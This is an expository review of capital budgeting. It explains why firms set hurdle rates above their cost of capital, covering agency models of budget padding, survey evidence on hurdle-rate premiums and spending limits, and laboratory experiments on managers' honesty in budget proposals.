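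The reason is probably that investment changes how much work a manager can avoid by hiding good news. Suppose a manager knows that a project will bring in $1 million more than headquarters expects. If an hour of the manager's work brings in $10,000, the manager can work 100 hours less and still meet the target. If extra machinery complicates the factory and an hour of work brings in only $8,000, hiding the same $1 million saves the manager 125 hours. Headquarters then has a reason to spend less on machinery. If the investment is software that raises the value of an hour to $12,500, the manager saves only 80 hours, and headquarters has a reason to spend more. But a larger investment may also give the manager more to hide. If the hidden amount grows to $1.5 million, the manager saves 120 hours even with the software, and headquarters again has a reason to ration.

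A company might therefore set a strict standard for equipment that complicates production and a looser one for tools that make its managers more productive. This is another argument against a single hurdle rate for the whole company.

Funding can also affect how hard other employees work. In *Firm Investment and Stakeholder Choices*, top executives know more about the company's prospects than lower-level managers do, and those managers treat investment as a sign that the prospects are good. If headquarters funded everything, the managers would learn little from its approval. Rationing can make approval more encouraging, although it presumably also makes refusal more discouraging.

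### A new project every year

Antle and Fellingham (1990), in *Resource Rationing and Organizational Slack in a 2-Period Model*, extend the padding problem to two periods. The manager has private information about a new, unrelated project in each period. Headquarters may do better by making next year's terms depend on this year's report than by using the one-period cutoff twice. *The role of budgets and variances in repeated investment decisions* (1990) examines promises about next year's terms as a reason for long-term contracts, even when headquarters learns nothing from one year that helps it in the next.

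Suppose the company can build one plant each year. Each plant's receipts are worth $120 million, and its cost is equally likely to be $80 million or $100 million. Headquarters earns an average of $20 million a year whether it pays $100 million for every plant or refuses to pay more than $80 million, so it earns an average of $40 million over two separate years.

Headquarters can earn $45 million by linking the two years. A manager who reports a cost of $80 million in the first year gets $90 million, and headquarters promises to pay $100 million for the second plant whatever it costs. A manager who reports $100 million gets $100 million, but headquarters will then pay no more than $80 million for the second plant. If the first plant costs $80 million, an honest manager has $10 million of slack in the first year and expects another $10 million in the second. Lying would bring $20 million in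 the first year and nothing in the second, so the manager has no reason to do it. Headquarters funds every plant in the first year and rations in the second only after a high report.

The promise works only if managers expect to be in the same job next year and believe headquarters will keep it. In this example, headquarters gains nothing by breaking the promise because both second-year rules earn it the same amount, but in most cases it would gain by doing so.

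Rationing has a further drawback if a division's costs stay the same from year to year. Antle and Bogetoft (2018), in *Procurement with Asymmetric Information About Fixed and Variable Costs*, assume that a supplier the buyer turns away in the first period is unavailable in the second. Suppose a plant's output is worth $120 million in the first year and $160 million in the second, and its annual cost, anywhere from $80 million to $120 million, is the same in both years. The best cutoff for the first year alone is $100 million. But that would exclude a division with costs of $105 million, which would be well worth having in the second year, so headquarters should raise the first-year cutoff to $110 million.

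If the output becomes less valuable over time, headquarters, as the buyer, can treat each year separately. When the quantity changes, Antle and Bogetoft find that it should leave more slack in the first period and ration more strictly in the second. The change also gives the supplier a new way to pad its costs. It can claim before an expansion that most of last year's cost was variable and will grow with output, or before a cutback that most of it was fixed.

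### Continuing bad projects and dropping good ones

Many companies fund large projects in stages. He and colleagues describe stage-gate procedures, in which a company commits substantial capital to a project only after judging it valuable enough. If a project falls short, the company may hold it, cancel it or send it back for revision.

Baiman and colleagues study a project with a research stage and an implementation stage. Only the manager knows what the research costs. The manager can't turn excess funding into cash but can spend it on things like lavish offices. Headquarters can't recover that money if it abandons the project, but the manager enjoys what it bought only if the project continues, so the decision to continue works as a reward.

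Suppose the research costs either $10 million or $20 million, with equal probability. Afterwards, headquarters and the division learn what the project is worth from then on, which is equally likely to be $78 million, $6 million or −$3 million. If headquarters continues only when this value is positive, the research is worth $28 million on average, so it is worth funding at either cost. But to fund it in both cases, headquarters would have to pay $20 million every time, and would earn $8 million on average. If it funds the research only when the cost is $10 million, it earns $9 million on average.

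It does better still if it can commit to a rule for the later stage:

| Reported research cost | Research budget | Headquarters continues if the project is worth |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $13.3 million | $78 million, $6 million or −$3 million |
| $20 million | $20 million | $78 million |

A manager who can do the research for $10 million and says so is certain to get $3.3 million of slack. Claiming $20 million would give the manager a one-in-three chance of getting $10 million of slack, which is worth the same on average. Headquarters can now fund all the research, and it earns $9.8 million on average.

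After a low report, headquarters continues a project that will lose another $3 million, and after a high report it abandons one that would gain $6 million. Both decisions are part of the rule that keeps the division from overstating its initial request, though the first can look like a refusal to admit a mistake and the second like excessive caution. More generally, Baiman and colleagues find that headquarters still refuses some good research, though less than it would without such a rule, and that it abandons too many projects on average at the second stage. Within the same company, the hurdle rate for continuing can then be above the cost of capital for some projects and below it for others.

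These results depend on when the manager benefits from slack. If the manager can enjoy all of it during the research, headquarters has no reason to continue bad projects or drop good ones, and the best research budget is again a single cutoff. If headquarters can recover unused slack when it cancels a project, it never continues a losing one. Headquarters must also commit firmly to the rule, because it has to spend money on a project that everyone knows is bad.

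### Delay instead of refusal

Headquarters can also make a division wait. Grenadier and Wang (2005), in *Investment Timing, Agency, and Information*, consider a project that the company can start at any time. Everyone can see part of the project's value, which changes from day to day, but only the manager knows the rest.

Even a company with no information problem should often wait until a project's NPV is well above zero, because starting now means giving up the chance to learn more. Let *K* be the cost and θ the privately known value. The best time to start is when the visible value reaches

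*P*\* = β/(β − 1) × (*K* − θ)

where β depends on the interest rate and on how fast and how unpredictably the visible value grows. With an interest rate of 6 percent, growth of 1 percent a year and volatility of 20 percent, β is 2. Suppose the project costs $100 million, and its private value is equally likely to be $20 million or $10 million. The company should start the better project when the visible value reaches $160 million and the weaker one when it reaches $180 million. Their NPVs are then $80 million and $90 million. A company that turns down projects with a positive NPV may therefore just be waiting sensibly.

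The manager of the better project could pretend it is the weaker one, wait until the visible value reaches $180 million, and keep the hidden $10 million. To prevent this, headquarters has to pay a bonus of about $7.9 million when the better project starts on time. If headquarters instead makes the weaker project wait for $200 million, the manager would have to wait longer to gain from pretending, so a bonus of $6.4 million is enough.

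When the visible value is $180 million, making the weaker project wait for $200 million lowers its value only slightly, from $90 million to about $89 million. The visible value has about a 5 percent chance of never reaching $200 million, in which case the company never builds the project. In the one-period models, headquarters loses a refused project for good, so those models may overstate how much value discipline sacrifices when projects can wait.

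The delay is shorter when headquarters must also motivate effort. If the manager will work to find a better project only for a bonus of at least $7 million, headquarters must pay at least that much anyway. It then needs to delay the weaker project only until about $191 million. If the necessary bonus is $7.9 million or more, the company starts both projects at the right time. As in the models of search, headquarters needs to ration less when the manager expects a larger reward.

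Grenadier and Wang also consider managers who are less patient than the owners, perhaps because they want to run a larger company soon or expect to change jobs. These managers may start projects too early. The best hurdle can also change as a project proceeds. In a model by Feng and Westerfield (2016), the manager can misuse capital and secretly change the project's risk, and headquarters can implement the best contract with a hurdle rate that varies over time.

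The table lists how each change in assumptions affects the best hurdle. A higher cost cutoff counts as a lower hurdle.

| Model | Assumption changed | Effect on the best hurdle |
|---|---|---|
| Arya and colleagues | The manager must search for the project | Falls, if headquarters can commit to leaving slack |
| Dutta and Fan | The manager's work improves the project | Falls, sometimes below the cost of capital |
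| Bernardo and colleagues | The manager must create the opportunity | High for weak projects, low for strong ones |
| Chen and Jiang | The manager must gather information but hides nothing | Rises above the cost of capital |
| *Project Evaluation and Control in Decentralized Firms* | Capital changes how productive effort is | Stays high if they are substitutes; may rise or fall if they are complements |
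| Antle and Fellingham | A new, unrelated project arrives in the second period | Can fall in the first period and depend on the first report in the second |
| Antle and Bogetoft | Costs last, and a refused supplier leaves | Often falls in the first period |
| Baiman and colleagues | The manager enjoys slack only if the project continues | Falls for research; later falls after low cost reports and rises after high ones |
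| Grenadier and Wang | The project can start later | Unchanged for the better project; rises for the weaker one, which starts late |

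## What surveys of firms show about hurdle rates and internal spending limits

In the models, a company sets a high hurdle rate or a spending cap because its divisions would otherwise pad their costs or grow too large. Real companies have other reasons to demand high returns, and much of the gap between their hurdle rates and their cost of capital comes from accounting conventions.

### How large the premium is

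*Corporate Discount Rates* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025) explains where the average premium of three percentage points comes from. Research assistants spent about two and a half years reading 74,000 paragraphs from conference calls held from 2002 to 2021. On a 2014 call, for example, the software company Intuit put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5 percent and its hurdle rate at 15 percent. Across 1,284 companies, the average hurdle rate was 15.7 percent. Companies' own estimates of their cost of capital averaged 8.4 percent.

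More than half of that 7.3-point gap probably makes up for overhead missing from project forecasts, rather than causing companies to refuse good projects. Many companies leave overhead, such as headquarters' planning and marketing costs, out of these forecasts and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. Suppose that new ovens cost $10 million, bring in $11.4 million after a year and add $400,000 of work at headquarters. They return 14 percent before overhead and 10 percent after it, so requiring 14 percent before overhead is as strict for these ovens as requiring 10 percent after it. For 15 percent of the hurdle rates, Gormsen and Huber could confirm that the forecasts included all overhead. Those rates averaged 11.5 percent, about three points above the cost of capital.

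Even three points may be a little high, because the 11.5 percent and the 8.4 percent come from different groups of companies. *Hurdle Rate Mistakes Reconsidered* (Wood, 2026) gives figures that Huber supplied for the companies that count all their overhead. Their median premium is two points, and only a tenth of them have a premium above four. If the food company's premium were two points, its hurdle rate would be 12 percent and it would build the packing line, which returns 12.2 percent.

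Earlier surveys found larger gaps between hurdle rates and the cost of capital. Poterba and Summers surveyed Fortune 1000 chief executives in 1990 and found an average hurdle rate of 12.2 percent after adjusting for inflation, or nearly 18 percent before. Jagannathan, Meier and Tarhan (2011), in *The Cross-Section of Hurdle Rates for Capital Budgeting*, wrote to 4,600 American finance chiefs in 2003 and got 127 replies. The average hurdle rate was 14.8 percent, about twice the cost of capital that the researchers calculated from market data. Barry (2024), in *Essays in Corporate Finance and Governance*, presents work with Carlin, Crane and Graham on six Duke University surveys, run between 2011 and 2022, that asked finance chiefs for both their hurdle rate and their cost of capital.

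| Source | Average hurdle rate | Average cost of capital | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagannathan and colleagues | 14.8% | about 7.4%, calculated by the researchers | about 7.4 |
| Barry | 13.9% | 8.8%, reported by firms | 5.1 |
| Gormsen and Huber, all firms | 15.7% | 8.4%, reported by firms | 7.3 |
| Gormsen and Huber, all overhead counted | 11.5% | 8.4%, reported by firms | 3.1 |

Only the last row removes the effect of overhead, so the other rows probably overstate how much capital companies ration. In Barry's surveys, the premium also varied with company size, averaging 5.8 points at companies with sales below $1 billion and 3.8 points at larger ones.

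### Why surveys disagree about how many firms add a premium

Barry finds that 78 percent of companies set their hurdle rate above their cost of capital. But a survey by Bruner, Eades, Harris and Higgins (1998), cited by Gormsen and Huber, found that 89 percent of companies use the cost of capital as their discount rate. Read literally, the two results cannot both be true of the same companies.

Survey results may differ because the surveys asked different questions. A company can discount receipts at 10 percent and still reject any project that returns less than 13 percent. Its finance chief would report the 13 percent rate to the Duke surveys, which asked for the rate "an investment must beat in order to be adopted", but the 10 percent rate to a survey that asked about discounting.

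Overhead also makes the surveys harder to compare, because a company that raises its hurdle rate only to cover overhead counts as adding a premium in one survey but might not describe itself that way in another. Wood reports that among companies that count all their overhead, the premium is zero at the 10th percentile and two percentage points at the median, so between 50% and 90% of them add one. This suggests that premiums are common even when companies don't need them to cover overhead.

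### What the premium does to investment

Companies act on these rates. Gormsen and Huber find that when a company raises its hurdle rate by one percentage point, its net investment over the next year falls by about 0.8 percent of its capital stock. A company with $1 billion of plant and equipment would invest about $8 million less. They compare each company with itself over time, and the estimate barely changes when they control for the company's market value or for analysts' profit forecasts. Still, a company that privately expects trouble might both raise its hurdle rate and cut investment because of it.

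A premium in the hurdle rate could be harmless if it only offset inflated forecasts. If every manager adds three points to the forecast return, a 13 percent hurdle rate admits the same projects as a 10 percent rate applied to honest forecasts. Realized returns suggest that premiums do more than this. On 211 occasions, a company mentioned both its hurdle rate and what a particular project had earned. Companies with hurdle rates one point higher reported returns about 1.3 points higher. Managers choose which projects to mention to investors, so the sample may favor successful projects, but the pattern is what one would expect if high hurdle rates shut out weaker projects.

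The effect may be large enough to show up in national figures. Economists often predict investment from Tobin's Q, the market value of companies' capital divided by what it would cost to replace. When Q is above 1, a dollar of new capital adds more than a dollar of market value, and companies should expand. Gormsen and Huber correct Q for the fact that managers discount future receipts more heavily than investors do:

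adjusted Q = Tobin's Q ÷ (1 + premium × duration)

Gormsen and Huber put duration, the average wait for a company's future cash, at 20 years. If Tobin's Q is 2, a premium of three points reduces it to 2 ÷ (1 + 20 × 0.03) = 1.25, and a premium of five points reduces it to 1, at which companies have no reason to expand. They report that the average premium in the United States rose from three points in 2002 to five in 2020. By 2019, American companies' total investment had fallen short of what the uncorrected Q predicted by about 20 percent of the capital stock. The corrected Q leaves little of that shortfall unexplained. Gormsen and Huber's data begin in 2002, however, so the comparison depends on an estimate of the 1990 premium that they pieced together from Poterba and Summers's survey.

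### What finance chiefs say about their divisions

The most direct evidence on why companies include a premium in their hurdle rates comes from Hoang, Gatzer and Ruckes (2025), in *The Economics of Capital Allocation in Firms*. In April 2010 they sent a questionnaire to the finance chiefs of 992 companies in 11 Western European countries, all with at least two lines of business, and 115 completed it. More than half the replies came from German-speaking countries.

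The answers support the models' basic premises. Among the finance chiefs, 71 percent agreed that division managers know more about their businesses than headquarters does, and 56 percent agreed that managers prefer running large divisions to small ones. About 51 percent said that divisions forecast higher cash flow and NPV than they achieve, though some of that could be honest optimism. Only 11 percent thought that managers would work harder if their divisions were independent companies. Several of the models assume that managers want to avoid effort, but if the finance chiefs are right, this problem is much less common than wanting a larger division.

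Hoang and colleagues then asked how important each of nine practices was for getting truthful forecasts. They told respondents to answer "not important" if the company used a practice for some other reason. Inflated hurdle rates came third, with 53 percent calling them very or highly important. That figure is the share that consider the premium important for the reason the padding models give, so it is more useful evidence than a count of companies that add a premium.

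Hoang and colleagues also averaged each finance chief's answers about selfish or half-hearted behavior by division managers and split the companies at the median of those averages. The table shows some of the practices for each half. The last row comes from a separate question on whether the company uses an internal spending limit at all.

| Practice | All firms | Milder agency problems | More severe agency problems |
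|---|---|---|---|
| Tying managers' pay to the whole firm's results | 73% | 62% | 84% |
| Requiring information that headquarters can verify | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Setting hurdle rates above the cost of capital | 53% | 62% | 44% |
| Auditing investments afterwards | 44% | 41% | 47% |
| Giving more performance pay to managers who claim better prospects | 17% | 14% | 23% |
| Limiting a division to its own cash flow | 26% | 18% | 41% |

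The third row fits the theory poorly. If companies inflate hurdle rates to discipline their divisions, those with the least disciplined divisions should care most about hurdle rates, but they care less than other companies do. The difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, however, and comparing nine practices across a dozen ways of dividing the companies would produce a few such differences by chance.

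If the difference is real, it could mean that hurdle rates work, so that companies relying on them have fewer problems left to report. A single survey cannot rule that out. But the pattern also fits the distinction between managers who pad costs and managers who want larger divisions. The severity score is based on questions about size, lobbying, effort and commitment to the company's goals, not about padding. A manager who wants a larger division can get past a higher hurdle with a higher forecast, so it would make sense for a company with many such managers to rely on verified information, performance pay and spending limits instead, which is roughly what the table shows. The only other practice that mattered less in companies with severe problems was the use of rules, such as payback periods, that penalize distant receipts. The difference there was small, but a manager can get past those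 rules with an optimistic forecast too.

Gormsen and Huber found 123 calls on which managers explained why their hurdle rate exceeded their cost of capital or why they had not lowered it. In 59 percent of these, managers argued that a high or stable rate creates value for investors, often by keeping investment disciplined. Ball, a packaging company, for instance, kept its hurdle rate at 9 percent although its cost of capital had fallen below 6 percent. These public explanations need more caution, because investors like to hear about discipline and a manager would probably give this answer whatever the original reason. In the Duke surveys that Barry uses, about 60 percent of the finance chiefs with a premium said it helps them prioritize projects, and over half mentioned risk or uncertainty about the cost of capital.

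### How companies limit what divisions spend

Nearly all the companies in the survey by Hoang and colleagues combine a budget with a size threshold, much as in the models of spending caps with audits. Divisions can approve smaller projects themselves, but 97 percent of companies require headquarters' approval for projects above a certain size. The median threshold is €500,000. On average, divisions spend 39 percent of the company's capital budget without explicit approval.

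Companies with more severe agency problems let their divisions spend 32 percent of the capital budget without approval, compared with 44 percent at other companies. They are also more than twice as likely to limit a division to the cash it generates. Models of empire building predict the direction of both differences, and the evidence on unapproved spending is statistically stronger than the evidence on hurdle rates. However, the same person rated the managers and described the rules, and a finance chief who distrusts the divisions may exaggerate both the agency problems and the restrictions.

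Limiting a division to its own cash flow is a crude spending cap because it ignores how much good investment the division is likely to have, which the caps in the models take into account. Under a cash-flow limit, a bakery division that earns $40 million a year in a shrinking market could spend all of it, while a frozen-food division that earns $5 million and has $20 million of good projects could not fund most of them. Jensen saw a similar problem in the oil industry, where money stayed with the businesses that had earned it. This may be why only a quarter of companies use a cash-flow limit.

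Headquarters approves 78 percent of the proposals it receives, but most of the screening may happen before proposals get there. Managers know the hurdle rate and have little reason to submit a project that won't meet it, and the median company receives only 20 proposals a year. The high approval rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that companies ration very little.

The finance chiefs gave less support to some of the theories about competition between divisions. At least sometimes, 84 percent of companies move money toward divisions with better opportunities, but 47 percent also spread capital more evenly than financial criteria suggest. Only 9 percent of the companies that spread it more evenly said an important reason was that favoring weak divisions strengthens managers' performance incentives, as one theory holds. The most common reason, at 37 percent, was that people judge a division's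 future in the company by its budget. A very small budget could demoralize a division that headquarters wants to keep.

### The value of waiting

A company may refuse a good project because it expects a better one. Jagannathan and colleagues argue that companies often run short of capable managers rather than money. Suppose the food company has only one team that can build a new plant, and must decide today on a plant with an NPV of $2 million. Next year's opportunity is equally likely to have any NPV from zero to $10 million, so it will be worth $5 million on average, or about $4.5 million today. If building today's plant would tie up the team through next year, the company should turn down anything worth less than $4.5 million, even if its divisions are honest.

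Among the companies they surveyed, market risk explained only 10 percent of the variation in hurdle rates, while indicators of the value of waiting explained 35 percent. Hurdle rates were higher at companies with fast growth in sales per employee, which may be short of managers. They were also higher at growth companies generally, even though these had a lower cost of capital. The European survey's results are consistent with this, since 79 percent of its finance chiefs rated having the staff and knowledge to carry out projects as very or highly important in allocating capital.

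Companies with more cash also had higher hurdle rates. Jagannathan and colleagues think these companies are saving for better projects. Jensen's argument would also explain this, because companies with spare cash have the most need to restrain spending. The correlation is therefore weak evidence for either theory over the other.

In a sharper test, Gormsen and Huber find that when a company's risk rises, its hurdle rate rises more if its assets are hard to sell or reuse. An option to wait is worth more when the future is uncertain and the company cannot undo its investment, as with a pipeline that has no resale value. The padding models also predict stricter rationing when headquarters is less certain about costs, but they give no special role to resale value, so the finding favors waiting as the explanation. The finding concerns changes in the premium and does not show that waiting accounts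 for most of it.

### Bargaining with sellers

*Project Development with Delegated Bargaining* starts from the fact that a project's cost is often negotiable. Suppose the food company's manager is buying the packing line from a seller who would accept as little as $9.5 million. At the 10 percent cost of capital, the line's receipts are worth $10.2 million, so if the two sides split the difference, the price is $9.85 million. At a 13 percent hurdle rate, the manager can pay at most about $9.93 million, and the same split gives a price of about $9.71 million. The higher rate saves the company about $135,000 on this deal. But the company also loses any line whose seller's minimum price is between $9.93 million and $10.2 million, so it benefits from the higher rate only if the savings on completed deals exceed the profit on the lost ones.

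The advantage comes from the manager treating the hurdle rate as fixed. Barry described the rate to Rice University's business school as "a line in the sand". The seller could more easily pressure a manager who could ask headquarters for an exception.

Barry reports patterns that fit this account. Premiums are larger at companies that invest heavily in property, plant and equipment, where negotiation probably matters most, and smaller at companies that already have a strong bargaining position. Companies also seem to aim for their hurdle rates. In about 9 percent of observations, a company's return on invested capital exceeds its hurdle rate by up to half a percentage point, while in only about 3.5 percent it falls short by up to that amount. No similar jump appears around the cost of capital. The jump at the hurdle rate is good evidence that companies take the rate seriously, but it would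 also appear if they set the rate just below what they usually earn.

Barry also finds that companies with a lower cost of capital have larger premiums, but this is weaker evidence of bargaining than it seems. If two companies both use a 13 percent hurdle rate out of habit, a company with an 8 percent cost of capital will have a larger premium than one with a 10 percent cost, even without any bargaining. An error in a company's estimate of its cost of capital would have the same effect.

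The evidence on market power is also mixed. Among companies that sell mainly to other businesses, Barry finds smaller premiums where price markups are higher, which he reads as a sign of bargaining power. Gormsen and Huber use a similar measure of markups for listed companies generally and find larger premiums where markups are higher. They suggest that companies with little competition can pass up profitable investments. Both findings could be right, since the samples differ, but markups evidently measure more than one thing.

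The bargaining explanation can be true alongside the others. Barry argues that a high hurdle rate helps a company in negotiations whatever the reason for it, so companies that adopted one to control their divisions may lose less from it than the models suggest, and have less reason to abandon it.

### Lasting limits on finance

Wood thinks that most premiums reflect a shortage of money. Few companies are in distress, but Wood argues that healthy, growing ones also face a ceiling on finance, because heavy borrowing is risky, shareholders dislike new share issues and expect steady dividends, and profits are limited. A company that plans ahead stays within the ceiling by raising its hurdle rate until it has enough money for all the projects that pass, so the premium is the shadow price of a budget that headquarters did not choose.

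The ceiling links growth to profit. Let *g* be the growth rate of sales, *k* the investment needed for each extra dollar of annual sales, *x* the largest share of investment that outsiders will finance, *f* the money the company must add to its financial reserves for each dollar it invests, and *e* the largest share of profit it can keep after interest, taxes and dividends. The company can sustain its growth only if

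profit margin ≥ (1 + *f* − *x*) × *g* × *k* ÷ *e*

Suppose a company needs 80 cents of investment for each extra dollar of sales. It can finance 40 percent of that investment from outside, adds 10 cents to reserves per dollar invested, and keeps half its profit. Each dollar invested therefore requires 70 cents of retained profit. To grow by 10 percent a year, the company needs a profit margin of 0.7 × 0.10 × 0.8 ÷ 0.5, or 11.2 percent. If its margin is only 8 percent, it can grow by about 7.1 percent a year and has to refuse the remaining projects, even good ones.

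Wood's evidence is indirect. The most profitable companies tend to grow fastest, which is consistent with good companies having more projects than they can fund. Hurdle rates also take about as many years to respond to the cost of capital as companies' bonds take to mature. Gormsen and Huber's explanations (risk, financial distress and market power) together account for less than a tenth of the differences in premiums between companies. This leaves room for another explanation but does not favor Wood's in particular.

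Gormsen and Huber find higher premiums at companies that score high on a standard index of financial constraints. But most companies in their sample are large and score low on the index, and those companies have premiums too. The index may not measure the longer-term ceiling that Wood has in mind. In the European survey, 35 percent of companies that felt short of capital said inflated hurdle rates were important for getting truthful forecasts, compared with 61 percent of the others. This suggests that discipline and scarcity are separate motives for high hurdle rates, found in different companies.

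It can be hard to distinguish a financial constraint from a limit that a company chooses. The pipeline company Kinder Morgan said in 2016 that it required a 15 percent return because it wanted to pay for its investments and its dividend from its own cash flow. Gormsen and Huber treat this as a financial constraint, but the company described a limit that it wanted to keep.

If high hurdle rates are a mistake or a habit, pressure from investors to lower them would lead to useful investment, but if Wood is right, it would push sound companies into spending money they cannot raise.

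### Rates that companies rarely revise

Part of the premium may exist because companies have not updated their hurdle rates. If a company sets a 13 percent hurdle when its cost of capital is 12 percent and keeps it when that cost falls to 10 percent, the premium grows from one percentage point to three, even though the company has not decided to ration capital more strictly.

The premium of hurdle rates over the cost of capital rose at many companies after 2002. Gormsen and Huber find that when a company's cost of capital changes, its hurdle rate hardly moves within two years. After three or four years it has moved by about a quarter of the change, and after twelve or more by about 60 percent. Around 70 percent of companies revise their estimate of the cost of capital within two years, so ignorance of the change does not explain the delay. In a simulation, slow adjustment alone produced more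 than half of the rise in the average premium. It cannot explain why companies already had a premium in 2002, and it explains the rise better for some companies than for others. Companies with little market power lowered their hurdle rates as capital became cheaper, while those with more market power mostly did not.

In the padding model, the best hurdle rate changes as soon as the cost of capital does. For the plant that costs between $80 million and $120 million and brings in $12 million a year forever, a fall in the cost of capital from 10 to 8 percent lowers the best hurdle rate from 12 to about 10.4 percent, or nearly 0.8 points for each point. Companies eventually adjust by a broadly similar amount, but they take more than a decade. A defender of the model could reply that divisions will believe in a rule only if it stays fixed. That could plausibly explain a delay of a year or two,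 but it is harder to see why divisions would lose respect for a company that announced a lower rate every January by a published formula.

### What data would separate the explanations

Most of the evidence compares companies at one point in time, and several explanations predict the same differences. Studying how companies respond to particular changes would better distinguish these explanations. A company that receives unexpected money, such as a large legal settlement, should lower its hurdle rate only if Wood is right about the shortage. If the company hires more project managers, the value of waiting should fall. If its suppliers switch from negotiation to fixed list prices, a premium that exists for bargaining would no longer be useful. If new accounting software lets headquarters see projects' true costs, the premium should shrink only where it existed to prevent padding.

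Differences in hurdle rates within a company would help too. The padding models imply a higher rate where headquarters knows least about costs, and the bargaining model implies one where more of the cost is open to negotiation. But most companies use a single rate for everything, which fits poorly with the padding models and means these comparisons are rarely possible.

The surveys also do not test the models' central claim, because none of them tracks whether divisions ask for less when the rule becomes stricter. A researcher could compare a company's funding requests for similar projects before and after it raised its hurdle rate, but lower requests might mean either less padding or smaller projects. The final accounts would not show which, because a manager who pads a budget usually spends all of it, and the padded figure is then recorded as the cost.

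## What laboratory experiments show about padded budgets

Finance chiefs can say that their divisions exaggerate, but they don't know what any particular project needed. In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the true cost and so knows exactly how much padding there is.

Most of these experiments turn Antle and Eppen's model into a game. *The Robustness of Honesty Effects on Budget Proposals* (Douthit and Stevens, 2015) uses a version in which one student plays headquarters and another plays the division's manager. A project brings in 200 experimental dollars, and its cost is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 200. As in the model, only the manager learns the cost, and the manager keeps any funding above it. But headquarters accepts or refuses the manager's proposed budget instead of committing to a rule in advance. If it refuses, neither earns anything from the project. The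 students play 20 rounds with changing, anonymous partners.

A manager who cares only about money should ask for almost 200 every time, and headquarters should accept, because a tiny gain is better than none. Researchers measure departures from this by dividing the slack managers claim by the slack they could have claimed. If the cost is 80, a manager who asks for 140 claims 60 of a possible 120, or half.

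### How much people pad

*Who's the Boss*, a review of these experiments, describes some in which a participant plays headquarters and others in which headquarters follows a fixed rule, either accepting every budget or applying the hurdle rate that theory recommends. In *Honesty in Managerial Reporting*, Evans, Hannan and colleagues (2001) let managers set their own budgets. Many managers still gave honest or partly honest reports, which left more money for the firm. But a modest request doesn't prove that a manager dislikes lying, because the manager may just think that headquarters deserves a decent share.

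In *The effect of honesty and superior authority on budget proposals*, Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2008) separated these motives by changing the wording of the proposals. Some managers had to state the project's cost as a fact, while others proposed how to split its profit, which they could do without lying. When managers had the final say, those who had to state the cost took about 25 percent less slack. When headquarters could refuse the budget, the wording made no difference. Questionnaire answers suggest that managers who faced a possible refusal saw the exchange as a negotiation rather than a question of honesty. Since headquarters can refuse budgets in most companies, honesty seemed to matter little in practice.

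Douthit and Stevens suspected that concerns about fairness had hidden the effect. An honest report gives the whole profit to headquarters, and a manager who can see both sides' pay may find that unfair. They therefore told some managers, but not others, how much money headquarters started with. Headquarters could refuse the budget in both groups.

| Manager knows headquarters' pay | Manager must state the cost | Share of possible slack claimed | Budgets refused | Headquarters' average gain |
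|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 56% | 34% | 35.0 |
| Yes | Yes | 49% | 22% | 44.7 |
| No | No | 61% | 32% | 30.3 |
| No | Yes | 41% | 29% | 49.1 |

Having to state the cost reduced the claimed slack by a third when headquarters' pay was hidden. The reduction was smaller and only marginally significant when the pay was visible. Hiding the pay is probably more realistic, since managers in real companies rarely know how a project affects their superiors' pay.

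In a second experiment, headquarters also chose the manager's salary. Better-paid managers padded less, but the saving didn't cover the higher salary. Headquarters was more likely to refuse a budget of a given size if the manager had stated it as a fact, which suggests that people will give up money to punish a suspected lie.

### What honesty does to the best cutoff

In theory, if managers took everything they could, headquarters would do best in this game by committing to a cutoff of 100, which would earn it 50 on average. In the bottom row of the table, headquarters earned almost as much, 49, without committing to any cutoff, because the managers did not take everything they could.

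Antle and Eppen's rule makes no use of this restraint, because it pays every funded project the same sum. Brunner and Ostermaier contrast it with what Evans and colleagues call a modified trust contract, under which headquarters pays the reported cost up to a limit. If that limit equals the flat sum, a manager who always pads receives the same amount under both rules, but an honest manager costs headquarters less under the modified trust contract.

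The plant has receipts worth $120 million and costs anywhere from $80 million to $120 million. The table shows headquarters' average gain, in millions of dollars, if some managers always report the true cost and the others always claim as much as the rule allows.

| Share of honest managers | Flat sum of 100 | Reported cost, up to 100 | Reported cost, up to 120 | Best limit | Gain at the best limit |
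|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 50% | 10 | 12.5 | 10 | 107 | 13.3 |
| 80% | 10 | 14 | 16 | 113 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 20 | 120 | 20 |

When a limit of 100 turns away an honest manager whose plant costs 105, headquarters loses $15 million that it could have had by paying the reported cost. Once more than two-thirds of managers are honest, headquarters does better by believing every report than by keeping the limit of 100. If *h* is the share of honest managers, the rule for funding a project becomes

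*V* − *c* ≥ (1 − *h*) × *F*(*c*)/*f*(*c*)

The figures are the same if every manager is partly honest and claims, say, half of the slack available below the limit. The managers in Douthit and Stevens's experiment gave up between 39 and 59 percent of the possible slack. At those rates, the best limit for the plant would be about $105 million to $108 million instead of $100 million. Headquarters would still turn down some good plants, but fewer than under the standard model.

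Hafalir and Menzies, in *A Generalized Principal-Agent Model with Lying Costs*, assume that managers dislike lying. If the dislike is strong enough, headquarters can offer the terms it would choose if it knew everything the manager knows. Otherwise, a modified contract still does better than the classic one. In the earlier example of a plant that costs either $80 million or $110 million, headquarters could earn at most $20 million on average. Suppose lying feels as bad to the manager as losing $24 million of slack. Headquarters can then pay $110 million for the expensive plant and $86 million for the cheap one. The manager of the cheap plant has no reason to lie, and headquarters builds every plant and earns $22 million on average.

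### How managers react to a hurdle

These calculations assume that a limit doesn't change how honest managers are or whether they cooperate. An earlier experiment by Rankin, Schwartz and Young (2003) gives some support for setting a limit. Headquarters gained from announcing a binding limit, and it gained something even from announcing one it was free to break.

But some managers retaliate by reporting a cost above the limit when their project actually costs less. Headquarters then refuses the project and both sides lose money. Brunner and Ostermaier call this sabotage. Managers did it more when the player in the role of headquarters had chosen the limit, apparently to punish the distrust it implied. They did it less when they had to state the cost as a fact, since sabotage then required a lie. When both conditions held, managers sabotaged 11.12 percent of the projects they could have sabotaged,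 similar to the 13.14 percent in the 2003 experiment.

Ostermaier (2016), in *Reciprocity and honesty in capital budgeting*, points out that sabotage adds to the underinvestment that rationing already causes. With a limit of 100, headquarters would fund half of all possible plants if no managers retaliated, but only about 44 percent if managers sabotaged 11 percent of the funded plants. Headquarters would then do better to believe every report once about 57 percent of managers were honest, rather than 67 percent. Sabotage at this rate weakens the case for a limit but is too rare to overturn it when most managers pad. A permanent company-wide hurdle rate may provoke less sabotage than a limit that a superior sets for one manager.

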